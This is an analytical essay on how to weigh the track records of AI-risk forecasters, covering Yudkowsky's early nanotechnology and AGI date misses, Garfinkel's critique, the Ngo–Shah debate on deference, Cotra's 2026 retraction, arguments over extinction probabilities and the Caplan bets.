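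Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that once an AI was redesigning itself, its progress "should either flatline or FOOM". That rules out a long period in which AI does nearly all the research and progress continues at two or three times the old pace. The claim can't be judged yet because AI has not replaced human researchers. Hanson and Yudkowsky could make it much easier to grade by saying, before AI replaces them, how many months of steady progress would count against it.

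## Old claims never withdrawn, and how much they should count

Some old claims are wrong on any reading. In an essay he last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". It didn't. He was about twenty when he wrote this and now warns about a different technology, but he seems never to have specifically withdrawn the claim. How much should it still count against him?

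### Garfinkel's examples

Garfinkel opened *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* with two examples he considered fairly clear-cut. The first is Yudkowsky's guess about when nanotechnology would arrive. Yudkowsky mentioned a projection of about 2035, which he thought recent advances had overtaken, and believed that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, was saying 2013. His own guess was earlier than both. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse the technology and could destroy the planet with it, so he wanted superintelligent AI to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first planned to build AGI itself.

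The second example is Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast for that project, that his team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The range was wide, so the forecast as a whole failed only at the end of 2020. The institute also announced Flare, a programming language for building such an AI, and promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could. By 2005, judging from another of his posts, Yudkowsky still thought that a very small team of brilliant people could build AGI using a theory he was developing. Garfinkel saw little sign that this work had been useful to anyone building AI, but he admitted that he hadn't properly read the technical papers. The missed dates are much firmer evidence than Garfinkel's low opinion of the research.

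Three more examples depend on accepting somebody's criticism. The first is Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. The second is that he treated the early arguments for AI catastrophe as close to decisive. He recalls putting its probability at around 50% in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had large gaps. The third concerns "coherence arguments", which start from a theorem that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising some quantity, and conclude that advanced AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had objected that the theorem implies little about how an AI will behave. Garfinkel told readers to disregard any example that relied on a criticism they found unfair.

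Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would surely leave a better impression. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. Yudkowsky hadn't had time to check the essay, and Garfinkel thought there was about a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something in it. A reader deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky would most like to know how often he makes confident mistakes, but a sample chosen this way can only show that he has made some.

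Finally, Garfinkel charged that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these misses into account and tended to write as if his forecasting record were excellent. Garfinkel said this further lowered his trust in Yudkowsky's current judgments.

### Disavowals, quiet changes and retractions

Yudkowsky's defenders can point to his disavowal of everything he wrote before 2003. The disavowal has some value, because readers know not to take the old work as his present view. But it doesn't identify any particular mistake, so readers can't tell whether he has also abandoned the reasoning behind his mistakes. And if Garfinkel is right about 2005, the plan for a tiny team to build AGI was still in place after the period that Yudkowsky disavowed.

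Yudkowsky did examine one early mistake in detail. He has written about why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI, and about how he had planned to build AGI while ignoring how difficult and important it was to make it safe. In December 1998 he was arguing on a mailing list that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality, and Bostrom had to explain to him that a highly intelligent AI might have no wish to act morally. That error could have done far more harm than a wrong date, and Yudkowsky corrected it in public. In that account, though, he doesn't explain why he had expected to succeed within a decade. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026) also looks back at more recent work, considering how his and Soares's book of the previous year had aged.

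Most people change their minds quietly, by starting to say something else. Garfinkel couldn't tell when Yudkowsky stopped believing in imminent nanotechnology. A quiet change is good enough for a passing remark, but people who have given money or years of work because of a claim have a reasonable interest in knowing what was wrong with it. Ehrlich's change to the deadline in his famine forecast was worse, because readers of the new text couldn't see that an older version existed.

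The most useful retractions also explain the faulty reasoning, as Holden Karnofsky did in his 2016 essay *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. In 2012 he had published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute, arguing among other things that people could build AI as a tool that answers questions, which would avoid many of the dangers of an agent that acts by itself. In 2016 he explained that he had assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying and simply weren't bothering to reply to people like Yudkowsky. The difference between tools and agents had seemed likely to be one of those reasons. As he got to know the field, he found that the strong reasons he had imagined weren't there. Readers can now watch whether Karnofsky, or anyone else, again assumes that experts who stay silent have good arguments.

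Ajeya Cotra retracted a forecast ten months before its deadline. On 14 January 2026 she had predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. At the time, the best model managed tasks of about five hours. By March a newer one had reached about twelve, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts "much too conservative". She explained that the trend since 2019 had implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she had added a few in case progress had recently sped up.

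Anyone can check whether the retraction was justified, because she gave all these figures. On the old trend, task length doubled a little less than twice a year. Starting from twelve hours in March, even that trend would pass 30 hours by December, well above her median. The measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she might have conceded too early.

In October, Todd revisited his March 2025 article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which readers had accused of repeating company hype. He separated its main claim, that four sources of AI progress would keep working until 2028, from its numbers for the end of 2026. The claim has held up so far, but the numbers were too low. In November, Lifland and colleagues were equally specific about how unlikely the speed-up at Anthropic had been under their model. Both accounts are more informative than a bare admission of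 error like the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a Defense One report on experts who think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. A reader who sees only that headline doesn't learn who was wrong, about which claim, or with what stated confidence.

Readers should be a little cautious about these recent admissions. Cotra, Todd and Lifland all take AI risk seriously, and all three admitted that AI progress had been faster than they expected. That admission makes their larger warning sound more urgent, so it was easier to make than the opposite one would have been. In 2025 Lifland moved his dates later, which was a harder concession because critics used the change to mock the whole project. Karnofsky's retraction was also hard, because he had to accept that people he had publicly criticised had been right about something important.

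### How much to discount an old error

Mowshowitz thinks people now spend too much effort on old forecasts. "Past predictive failures are not what is important," he wrote in November 2026, because what matters is what happens next. That is good advice for someone who can assess the evidence directly, but everyone else has to rely partly on other people's judgment, and old failures are some of the only evidence of how good that judgment is. Mowshowitz uses them himself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he pointed out that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR estimated about two. He added that anyone who changed their forecast a lot after METR's report must have made a mistake earlier. That goes too far, because a forecaster can reason well and still be surprised, but a large surprise is a good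 reason to look for a mistake.

An old error should count for more if the forecaster was very confident, if the error is recent and resembles the claim now in question, and if the forecaster still reasons the same way.

Confidence is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster's dramatic claims come true either as often as the forecaster says or only 10% of the time. The table shows how strongly a failed claim supports the second possibility.

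| Stated confidence | Chance of failure if reliable | Chance of failure if overconfident | Evidence for overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 70% | 30% | 90% | 3 to 1 |
| 95% | 5% | 90% | 18 to 1 |

A reader can discount an old error by raising its ratio to a power between 0 and 1, which counts it as a fraction of a fresh error. If errors lose half their weight every ten years, the 27-year-old nanotechnology guess keeps about 15% of its weight. Yudkowsky gave no probability, but 70% is a reasonable interpretation, since he was prepared to build plans around the guess. The ratio of 3 to 1 then shrinks to 3^0.15, or about 1.2 to 1. A reader who began with a 50% probability that he was overconfident rather than reliable would end up at 54%. With a half-life of twenty years, the guess keeps 39% of its weight and the reader ends up at 61%.

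Nobody has measured the right half-life, and a claim's age matters mainly because people change. Direct evidence of whether a forecaster has changed should therefore replace the half-life when it exists. An old error should still count against a man in his late forties who reasons as he did at twenty, while even a recent error may deserve to be mostly forgiven if the forecaster has found and fixed the fault behind it. Yudkowsky hasn't retracted his early dates, which matters because it leaves readers with only his age to judge by, though it shouldn't count as a second offence.

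Garfinkel thought the nanotechnology guess was still informative for several reasons. Yudkowsky had already thought hard about the subject and belonged to the community that discussed it. Garfinkel also didn't consider twenty very young, and expected people's style of thinking at that age to persist. Above all, he thought the guess closely resembled Yudkowsky's current view, since both involve unusual confidence that a new technology will soon bring doom.

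Yudkowsky's old view resembles his current one less than it seems to. It had two parts, that nanotechnology would come soon and that people would almost certainly misuse it. Events refuted the first part. They never tested the second, which resembles his current near-certainty about AI, because the technology didn't arrive. He has also become much more cautious about dates. The website for his and Soares's book now says of smarter-than-human AI, "We don't know how long it will take" (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*). The old misses are therefore poor evidence about his present claims on timing, which commit him to little, and only indirect evidence about his confidence in catastrophe.

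The two early misses also shouldn't count as fully separate. Yudkowsky wanted his team to build AI quickly partly because he expected nanotechnology so soon, and both forecasts came from the same belief that technology was about to transform the world. Together, the misses are a reason to be slightly warier of his certainty. They would mean much more if a systematic review of his later writing had found the same habit.

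### Whether being original makes someone reliable

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's probabilities should still count, but no more than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He suggested that the average view of such people was a better guide, though still flawed because people who choose to study the risk may be unusually inclined to believe in it. He put his own estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high.

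Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, downvoted the essay and argued in the comments that most people without embarrassing forecasts have never made any big claims, often because they lacked Yudkowsky's early insights. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for it and still give more weight to the general direction of his views than to almost anyone else's. He also thought hindsight misleads people, because arguments that everyone now knows seem easy to have invented, and few people consider how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

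Ngo added that some people state the probability their own arguments support, while others first adjust it to allow for the fact that intelligent people disagree. A researcher whose arguments point to 90% might come down to 50% on learning that most colleagues say 10%. If Yudkowsky reports the first kind of number and his colleagues report the second, he will look less calibrated than they do even if his arguments are better. Rewarding the colleagues for this could leave everyone deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others. Forecasters can largely solve this problem by publishing both numbers. A reader who wants to know how likely catastrophe is needs the second kind, whichever Yudkowsky has been giving.

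Garfinkel replied that Ngo was addressing whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, which is a separate question from whether his probabilities are unusually accurate. By 2022 the people reading the essay already took AI risk seriously, so they mainly needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. Others had moved towards Yudkowsky's views, but Garfinkel didn't think this showed that Yudkowsky had been well calibrated. He imagined someone who in 2020 gave a 50% chance to full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their estimates, but only to a figure much closer to zero than to 50%. The person who gave the 50% estimate would have noticed something important but could still have been badly overconfident. Those five years have since passed without such a war.

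Evidence also suggests that a correct extreme prediction can be a sign of poor judgment. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), the management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang analysed economists' forecasts from a regular *Wall Street Journal* survey, along with two laboratory experiments. They found that forecasters who had correctly called extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall. People with poor judgment put too much trust in weak evidence, so they make extreme predictions more often, and some of those come true by luck.

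Suppose careful forecasters predict an extreme event in 2% of years and are right half the time, so they make a correct prediction in 1% of all years. Reckless forecasters predict one in 40% of years and make a correct prediction in only 3% of all years. If the two types are equally common, a forecaster who has just predicted an extreme event correctly is three times as likely to be reckless as careful. Counting failed predictions too would quickly tell them apart, since careful forecasters are right in half of their predictions and reckless ones in about one in thirteen.

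Yudkowsky's admirers often cite his early warnings about AI, but his early failed predictions should be considered too. A reader who gives the warnings full credit can't dismiss the misses of 1999 and 2001 as too old to count, because the warnings are only a few years newer. Denrell and Fang's result applies less directly to him, though, because they studied repeated predictions of measurable quantities. He made few dated forecasts, and much of his reputation rests on arguments, which readers can examine for themselves. The result applies more directly to people who are famous for one bold call. If AI companies' share prices collapse, for example, that will be a good reason to look at the rest of Ed Zitron's forecasts before deciding that he is good at prediction.

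### Whether the difference changes decisions

Shah called Ngo's position "overly research-centric". A researcher looking for ideas can take Yudkowsky's arguments seriously and ignore his exact probabilities, but someone deciding where to send money next month can't, because the probabilities affect that decision.

Ngo doubted that errors in Yudkowsky's probabilities would much affect decisions about grants. If the probabilities were twice as high as they should be, that would be a terrible result for a forecaster, but AI safety is so uncertain that misjudging a grant's value by a factor of two rarely changes whether to make it.

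Shah responded with cases where he thought the difference was far larger. Work on preventing engineered pandemics can only save humanity in the long run if AI doesn't destroy it first. Shah thought Yudkowsky put the chance of AI doom at about 99.99%, which would divide the value of that work by 10,000. At Shah's own estimate of under 50%, its value would fall by less than half. He also guessed that Yudkowsky would give existing alignment papers less than a 1% chance of turning a newcomer into an effective researcher, while Shah would give them more than 50%. His most extreme case was a proposed organisation to help Yudkowsky get more work done. Shah thought their estimates of its value relative to all other alignment research would differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Some of these figures were guesses and others had reached him second-hand. Ngo considered them uncharitable, and Shah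 became less confident in the 99.99% after hearing that someone who knew Yudkowsky's views doubted it.

Ngo then worked through the last case. He assumed that the organisation would be valuable only if a few of Yudkowsky's central claims were right, which Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo thinks 10% likely. Somebody who defers entirely to researchers like Ngo would use 0.1. Somebody who follows Ngo's advice would first halve Yudkowsky's 0.9 to correct for overconfidence, and then give the result 30% of the weight:

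0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The organisation looks about twice as valuable as before. Ngo considered this a small difference, given how uncertain everything else is.

Shah thought this was a crazy way to compare options. Applied to charity in general, it would imply that if a project's supporters were 90% sure of it and its critics 10% sure, it could be no more than about ten times as good as another. The calculation covers only the chance that Yudkowsky is right, and leaves out how much good the organisation would do if he is and how much the same money would do elsewhere.

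Each man's argument works for some of these cases. In the pandemic example, a reader might give Yudkowsky's 99.99% a weight of 30% and give the other 70% to researchers who put the chance of doom at 10%. The average is a 37% chance of doom, so the reader's estimate of the chance that humanity survives AI falls from 90% to 63%. The value of preventing pandemics falls in the same proportion, which is a modest change. The factor of 10,000 appears only if the reader defers to Yudkowsky completely.

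The organisation is different because one side expects so much from it. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks it would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, while the rest of the field could cut it by only 0.01. Suppose everyone else expects a cut of 0.03 points from the organisation and 1 point from the rest of the field.

| Weight on Yudkowsky's view | Organisation | Rest of the field | Better choice |
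|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53 points | 0.95 points | Rest of the field |
| 9% | 0.93 points | 0.91 points | About equal |
| 30% | 3.02 points | 0.70 points | Organisation |

Here the decision changes at a weight of about 9%, and Ngo gave Yudkowsky's worldview roughly 15 or 20%. Whoever claims the largest effects has a lot of influence on this kind of average, so readers need to know whether that person tends to exaggerate. The early record is most relevant here, because with both Flare and the plan to build AGI by about 2010, Yudkowsky or his institute greatly overestimated what their own work could achieve. If a reader therefore cuts the 10 points to one, the weight at which the organisation becomes the better choice rises from 9% to almost 50%.

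Ngo eventually proposed a different way to defer. The reader would find a compromise between the plans each worldview recommends, without averaging any probabilities. A worldview could have less influence over decisions that matter little to its plan in exchange for more influence over the crucial ones. Shah accepted this as a reasonable model but thought the weight given to each worldview would still matter, because every plan needs money and time. Lowering Yudkowsky's share from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of the reader's resources.

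They also disagreed about what the weights should depend on, and intuitively scored each kind of evidence out of ten for how well it predicts how much good following someone's advice would do.

| Evidence about a thinker | Ease of judging (Shah) | Link with future impact (Shah) | Ngo's view of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
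| A coherent worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How well their past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 | The best standard in principle |

Shah agreed with Ngo that nobody should choose whom to trust by literally calculating Brier scores, and that being right about the direction matters more than being calibrated. For example, Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra's report on biological anchors with predicting the AI boom, despite its late central date. A reader in 2020 would have done well to follow the report's general direction, but not to put off preparing because of the date.

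Ngo's strongest argument for judging advice was that it often doesn't depend on exact probabilities. Someone would probably have recommended working on the dangers of nanotechnology whether they gave it a 50% or a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. He thought Yudkowsky's advice had mainly led people to start technical research on AI safety much earlier than they otherwise would have, which he and Shah both considered clearly good. But Yudkowsky's record of advice is also mixed. Before he told people to make AI safe, he told them to build it as fast as possible so it would arrive before nanotechnology, and he later concluded that this plan had overlooked the most important problem.

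## Forecasters who decline to give dates or probabilities

A forecaster who gives no dates can't get one wrong. Since his early misses, Yudkowsky has mostly avoided naming years, though he remains almost certain that AI will kill everyone. The sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, think governments should disregard all estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction. Other people keep quiet because of their employer or because they fear ridicule. Some of these are good reasons to leave out a date, but some also cast doubt on the person's other confident claims.

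### Knowing whether but not when

Yudkowsky explained his refusal in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay attacking Cotra's report. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second by then, and they did in 2008. Human-level AI didn't follow, because its date also depended on how fast researchers learned to build it and how much computing power they would need, given what they knew. Yudkowsky argues that ignorance of any one of these factors is enough to ruin a predicted date. He thinks "AGI eventually" is much easier to predict, because people keep working on the problem and the human brain shows that it has a solution.

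The website for his and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument using the example of the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have told officials that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

This is a good reason not to name a year, but forecasters can still give a range of dates with probabilities, which is how they normally express uncertainty about timing. According to the website, people who need the exact day are out of luck, but hardly anyone asks for that. In the 2021 essay, Yudkowsky concedes that he must have some implicit probability distribution, because otherwise his plans would make no sense.

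The argument also supports only some of Yudkowsky's confident claims. It gives a reason to expect powerful AI at some point, but the claim that such AI will kill everyone needs separate support. By his own standard, anyone who says that some new feature of the far future is predictable faces "a significant burden of prior skepticism". Moravec's forecast failed because his date depended on several unknowns, and extinction also depends on several, including what goals the AI has and whether people can control it. Yudkowsky can reply that nearly every path leads to extinction, just as nearly every path leads to AGI eventually. His critics think many paths don't lead to extinction, and the difficulty of timing inventions doesn't help settle this central disagreement.

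Uncertainty about when AI will arrive can also make a forecaster less sure that it will cause extinction. Suppose a forecaster sees a 99% chance of extinction if AI arrives within ten years, but only a 60% chance if researchers have forty years to make it safe. If they consider the two timelines equally likely, their overall probability is about 80%. A forecaster who has no idea of the date can stay near 99% only if they believe the extra decades would hardly help.

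Forecasters who won't give a date can still name a condition that would count against their view. The prediction-market question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* applies if some humans are still alive 24 months after advanced AI systems start earning a larger share of world output than human workers do. Traders gave a 46% chance that Yudkowsky would then admit he was wrong. He might object that such an economy could run on AI less capable than the kind he warns about. The test would be much better if he agreed to the condition, or proposed another, before anyone knew the result.

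Yudkowsky gives two more personal reasons for not naming years. He fears that his "verbalized probabilities will be stupider than" his intuitions, and he worries that thinking about timelines harms people's mental health. If putting an intuition into words makes it worse, that applies to "almost certain" as well as "2035". Jotto999 replied in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky can't know how good his intuitions are without testing them. The concern about mental health could justify not publishing a date, but it is hard to reconcile with years of telling the public that they are doomed.

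### Whether anyone can justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain where that probability came from. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, but nothing like AI-caused extinction has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

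They also argue that a good record on other questions can't show whose small probabilities to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, overstating it ten-thousandfold. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, identifying the better forecaster reliably would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

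These figures depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to detect the exaggeration with the logarithmic score. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%. The exaggeration is detectable in principle, but nobody has close to 1,000 resolved questions about rare disasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion holds.

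They consider forecasts of AI milestones useful, and they agreed with the 96% probability that Metaculus users gave to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. They also don't object to estimates of extinction risk as an academic exercise or a guide to private decisions.

Their argument undermines confident predictions of doom, since a method that can't tell 1% from 0.01% can't support 99% either, but it equally undermines confidence that the risk is negligible. In the same essay they write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their defence is that only people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. That may be a sound principle for a liberal government, but who has to persuade whom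 has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

Astral Codex Ten warns of a "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, we can carry on as if everything is fine. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this by recommending policies that would help across a range of risks and do no harm if the risk is tiny. Their reader then asked whether those policies would also be good enough if the risk is high.

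Forecasters who don't want to give a single probability can still describe their uncertainty in numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts give three figures that add up to one: the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against one, and how much they don't know. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and nothing unknown. Another might mean 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 unknown, because a quarter of the little evidence they have points to catastrophe. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which of these an expert means.

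Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts could answer in Lohn's format without pretending to know more than they do. But ordinary scoring rules require a single probability for each event. An expert who reports 0.996 ignorance is being honest about the state of the evidence, but no outcome could count against them.

### Employers, races and the cost of a visible miss

An employer's restriction, such as the one OpenAI placed on Kokotajlo, fully excuses a forecaster for not giving a date and doesn't make their other claims less credible. The excuse ends when the forecaster leaves the company. Such restrictions do distort what the public hears, though, because employees whose views suit the company may find it easier to get permission to speak.

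Some people fear that announcing an early date would encourage companies or governments to race. Anthropic gave a related reason for removing data from METR's report, that it could help competitors. Fear of a race can justify delaying publication of a forecast, but not failing to record it. A forecaster can write down a full set of probabilities and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the text but that doesn't reveal it. When the text is published years later, readers can use the hash to check that it hasn't been changed. Forecasters should number the predictions they hash and promise to publish all of them, because otherwise they could hash twenty and publish only the best one.

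Forecasters may also withhold dates for fear of a visible miss. One of Yudkowsky's defenders on LessWrong called public timelines a no-win situation for people who warn about AI. If they are right, everyone is dead and nobody gives them credit, and if they are wrong, opponents use the miss to dismiss the whole warning. This fear is realistic, since critics were calling *AI 2027* a failed prediction before 2027 had begun. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky already faces this problem, because his name is synonymous with AI doom whether or not he gives a year.

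A sensible forecaster might withhold dates or probabilities for fear of ridicule, but that fear doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe an undated claim, which is just as hard to test whatever the forecaster's motives. Sceptics face the same risk, since they would look foolish if they gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030 and it arrived in 2028.

### The argument over "Beware boasting"

Jotto999's essay used the comparison with the financial pundit to criticize people who withhold forecasts but still take credit for foresight. Its main target was Yudkowsky, who had mocked Metaculus users for updating in "predictable directions" but had not entered a forecast of his own. By the essay's standard of registered, clear, numerical and numerous forecasts, he had no track record to boast about.

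The essay originally said that Yudkowsky had several times "claimed" to have a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo called this an unfair exaggeration. He wrote that he would have scoffed if Yudkowsky had really said so, but that the essay's quotations were more modest. Jotto999 crossed out "claimed" and wrote "implied". Kokotajlo added that he considered his AGI forecasts better than the typical one on Metaculus, but didn't claim a better record, because he barely had one. He also thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

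Yudkowsky replied that he had made a prediction. On 18 April 2022, after the Metaculus date for an early form of AGI had moved about five years closer, he publicly asked what Metaculus users would predict the site's forecast to be in three years. He said his question implied that the date would move again, which it did within a month, and called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one".

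Yudkowsky's question deserves very little credit as a prediction. As one commenter pointed out, if Metaculus's date for AGI hadn't moved, he could have said that he was only asking a question, and most people would have forgotten it. A Metaculus user added that such movements are common, and gave an 80% chance that the date would move at least five years closer at some point in the next three years and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years further away. It did both, going from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later back to March 2038.

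The crowd's jump in May 2022 was not clearly a mistake either. It followed the announcement of Gato, a DeepMind system that could play games, chat and control a robot arm. Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that Metaculus users should have expected this, since Gato combined already-published methods. But one of the forecasters explained that the question required a single system to do several unrelated things, and that the main doubt had been whether anyone would build one. Gato removed that doubt, and the forecaster moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. A large change was reasonable for that question, even if it revealed little about AI in general.

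Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended Yudkowsky on the narrower ground that he had only said Metaculus was wrong about one very hard question, which doesn't require being a better forecaster overall. Bensinger agreed that Yudkowsky shouldn't get much public credit, because he hadn't clearly said beforehand how far off the date was.

Bensinger also accused Jotto999 of a double standard. When Yudkowsky said that he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had good track records because of their general predictions, Jotto999 objected that only scored forecasts count. But Jotto999 approvingly shared Garfinkel's essay, which used equally informal evidence to criticise Yudkowsky's track record. Jotto999 answered that neither was a real forecasting record. But if someone who avoids scoring suggests that they have anticipated events well, critics can fairly point out their mistakes, because otherwise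 nobody could criticise any pundit.

Jotto999 is right that a few clear misses are enough to rebut a claim of unusual foresight. But a few misses or hits can't show whether someone's overall record is good or bad, so Bensinger was right to object to anyone who treats Garfinkel's examples as a score. Bensinger and Jotto999 also disagreed about how much scored forecasts would show. Bensinger guessed that a hundred forecasts of AI benchmarks from each prominent person would be 1–10% of the evidence about how well they reason about AGI. Jotto999 thought that people who were well calibrated over three years would be much more likely to be well calibrated over thirty.

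Some commenters gave a more mundane excuse for Yudkowsky, that Metaculus takes a lot of time and its points are worth nothing. In 2022 only about 600 users had more than 1,000 points, and one of them reached that level by forecasting six questions. The time needed explains why he doesn't compete across the site, but it is a weak excuse for not entering one probability distribution on the subject he considers most important.

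### Working out what someone believes

Readers can often set rough limits on what a silent forecaster believes. Yudkowsky has said that his behaviour points to a median for AGI "well before 2050", so he must give more than 50% to its arrival by then. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also contains a conditional date, "before say 2040(???)". He meant that if AI built with methods as inefficient as today's ends the world, it will probably do so before about 2040, because otherwise researchers would have found better methods first. Quoting the phrase as his date for AGI leaves out this condition.

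Limits like these allow only crude grading. Astral Codex Ten judged Yudkowsky's case for a date earlier than 2050 "basically on the mark", although AGI hadn't arrived and the new methods he had emphasised hadn't appeared. If AGI arrives in 2028, Yudkowsky will look better than Cotra's report, but nobody will be able to say how much better, because nobody knows whether he would have given that date 5% or 40% in 2021. By contrast, Cotra's critics could trace her error to one growth rate because she had published it.

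Sceptics reveal their views in passing too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling optimistic. That puts their limit for optimism near 0.015%, well below the superforecasters' 0.4%. This suggests what they consider a normal number, though it isn't an estimate of the risk.

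A forecaster's actions can reveal when they expect disaster if those actions would make sense only for some dates. Campaigning to halt AI shows that someone considers it dangerous but reveals little about their timeline, because the campaign would be reasonable whether their median was 2028 or 2048. Running down retirement savings would reveal more. Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is weaker evidence than he suggests. Someone who puts the probability of extinction by 2030 at 30% still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the loan afterwards, lenders want instalments long before then, and many worried people would rather spend their money on preventing the disaster. The absence of borrowing counts mainly against people who say they are almost certain that doom will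 come soon.

### What the Caplan bet implies

The best-known attempt to get Yudkowsky to give a number is his 2017 bet with Caplan. Yudkowsky took $100 and owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030. Caplan would also win, in principle, if someone deliberately used an AI under their control to end the world in the way they wanted. If either man dies, his heirs take over the bet, though Yudkowsky's heirs owe nothing unless they inherit more than $200.

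In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander read the bet as even odds on doom by 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". That reading ignores the thirteen years Yudkowsky has to use the money. If he can earn a real return of r a year, his $100 grows to $100(1 + r)¹³, and he breaks even when his probability of doom, q, equals 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2. If there is only a chance s that he repays when the world survives, the formula becomes q = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/(2s).

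| Yearly return above inflation | Break-even chance of doom if he always repays | Break-even chance if he repays 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 2% | 35% | 19% |
| 4% | 17% | 0% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Readers of the announcement raised both problems. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from a loan, and another reader thought the most important question was whether both parties would remember to settle.

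The sum is also too small to reveal much, and Yudkowsky had an unusual motive. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one that the Go program AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol and one that Donald Trump would not win the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky asked for this bet to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" and his own habit of losing. The terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world to survive.

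Yudkowsky did add that survival until 2030 felt like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck. Caplan also told a reader that these were the best odds he could get. Both remarks suggest that Yudkowsky took an early end seriously in 2017, but they don't support recording 50%, or any other precise figure, as his forecast.

Caplan's 2026 bet with Greg Colbourn also doubles the money, but it reveals more because it has less than four years to run, so interest matters much less. With a return of 2% above inflation, Colbourn breaks even at a 46% chance of doom by 2030, and even at 5.5% he needs about 38%. Colbourn has also stated his beliefs directly. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* quotes him as saying that AGI is zero to five years away and has about a 90% chance of causing doom. That earlier bet runs only to the end of 2027. Colbourn said he would have been more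 comfortable with five years but made an exception to get the bet done, so a bet's deadline can be earlier than the one its maker would choose.

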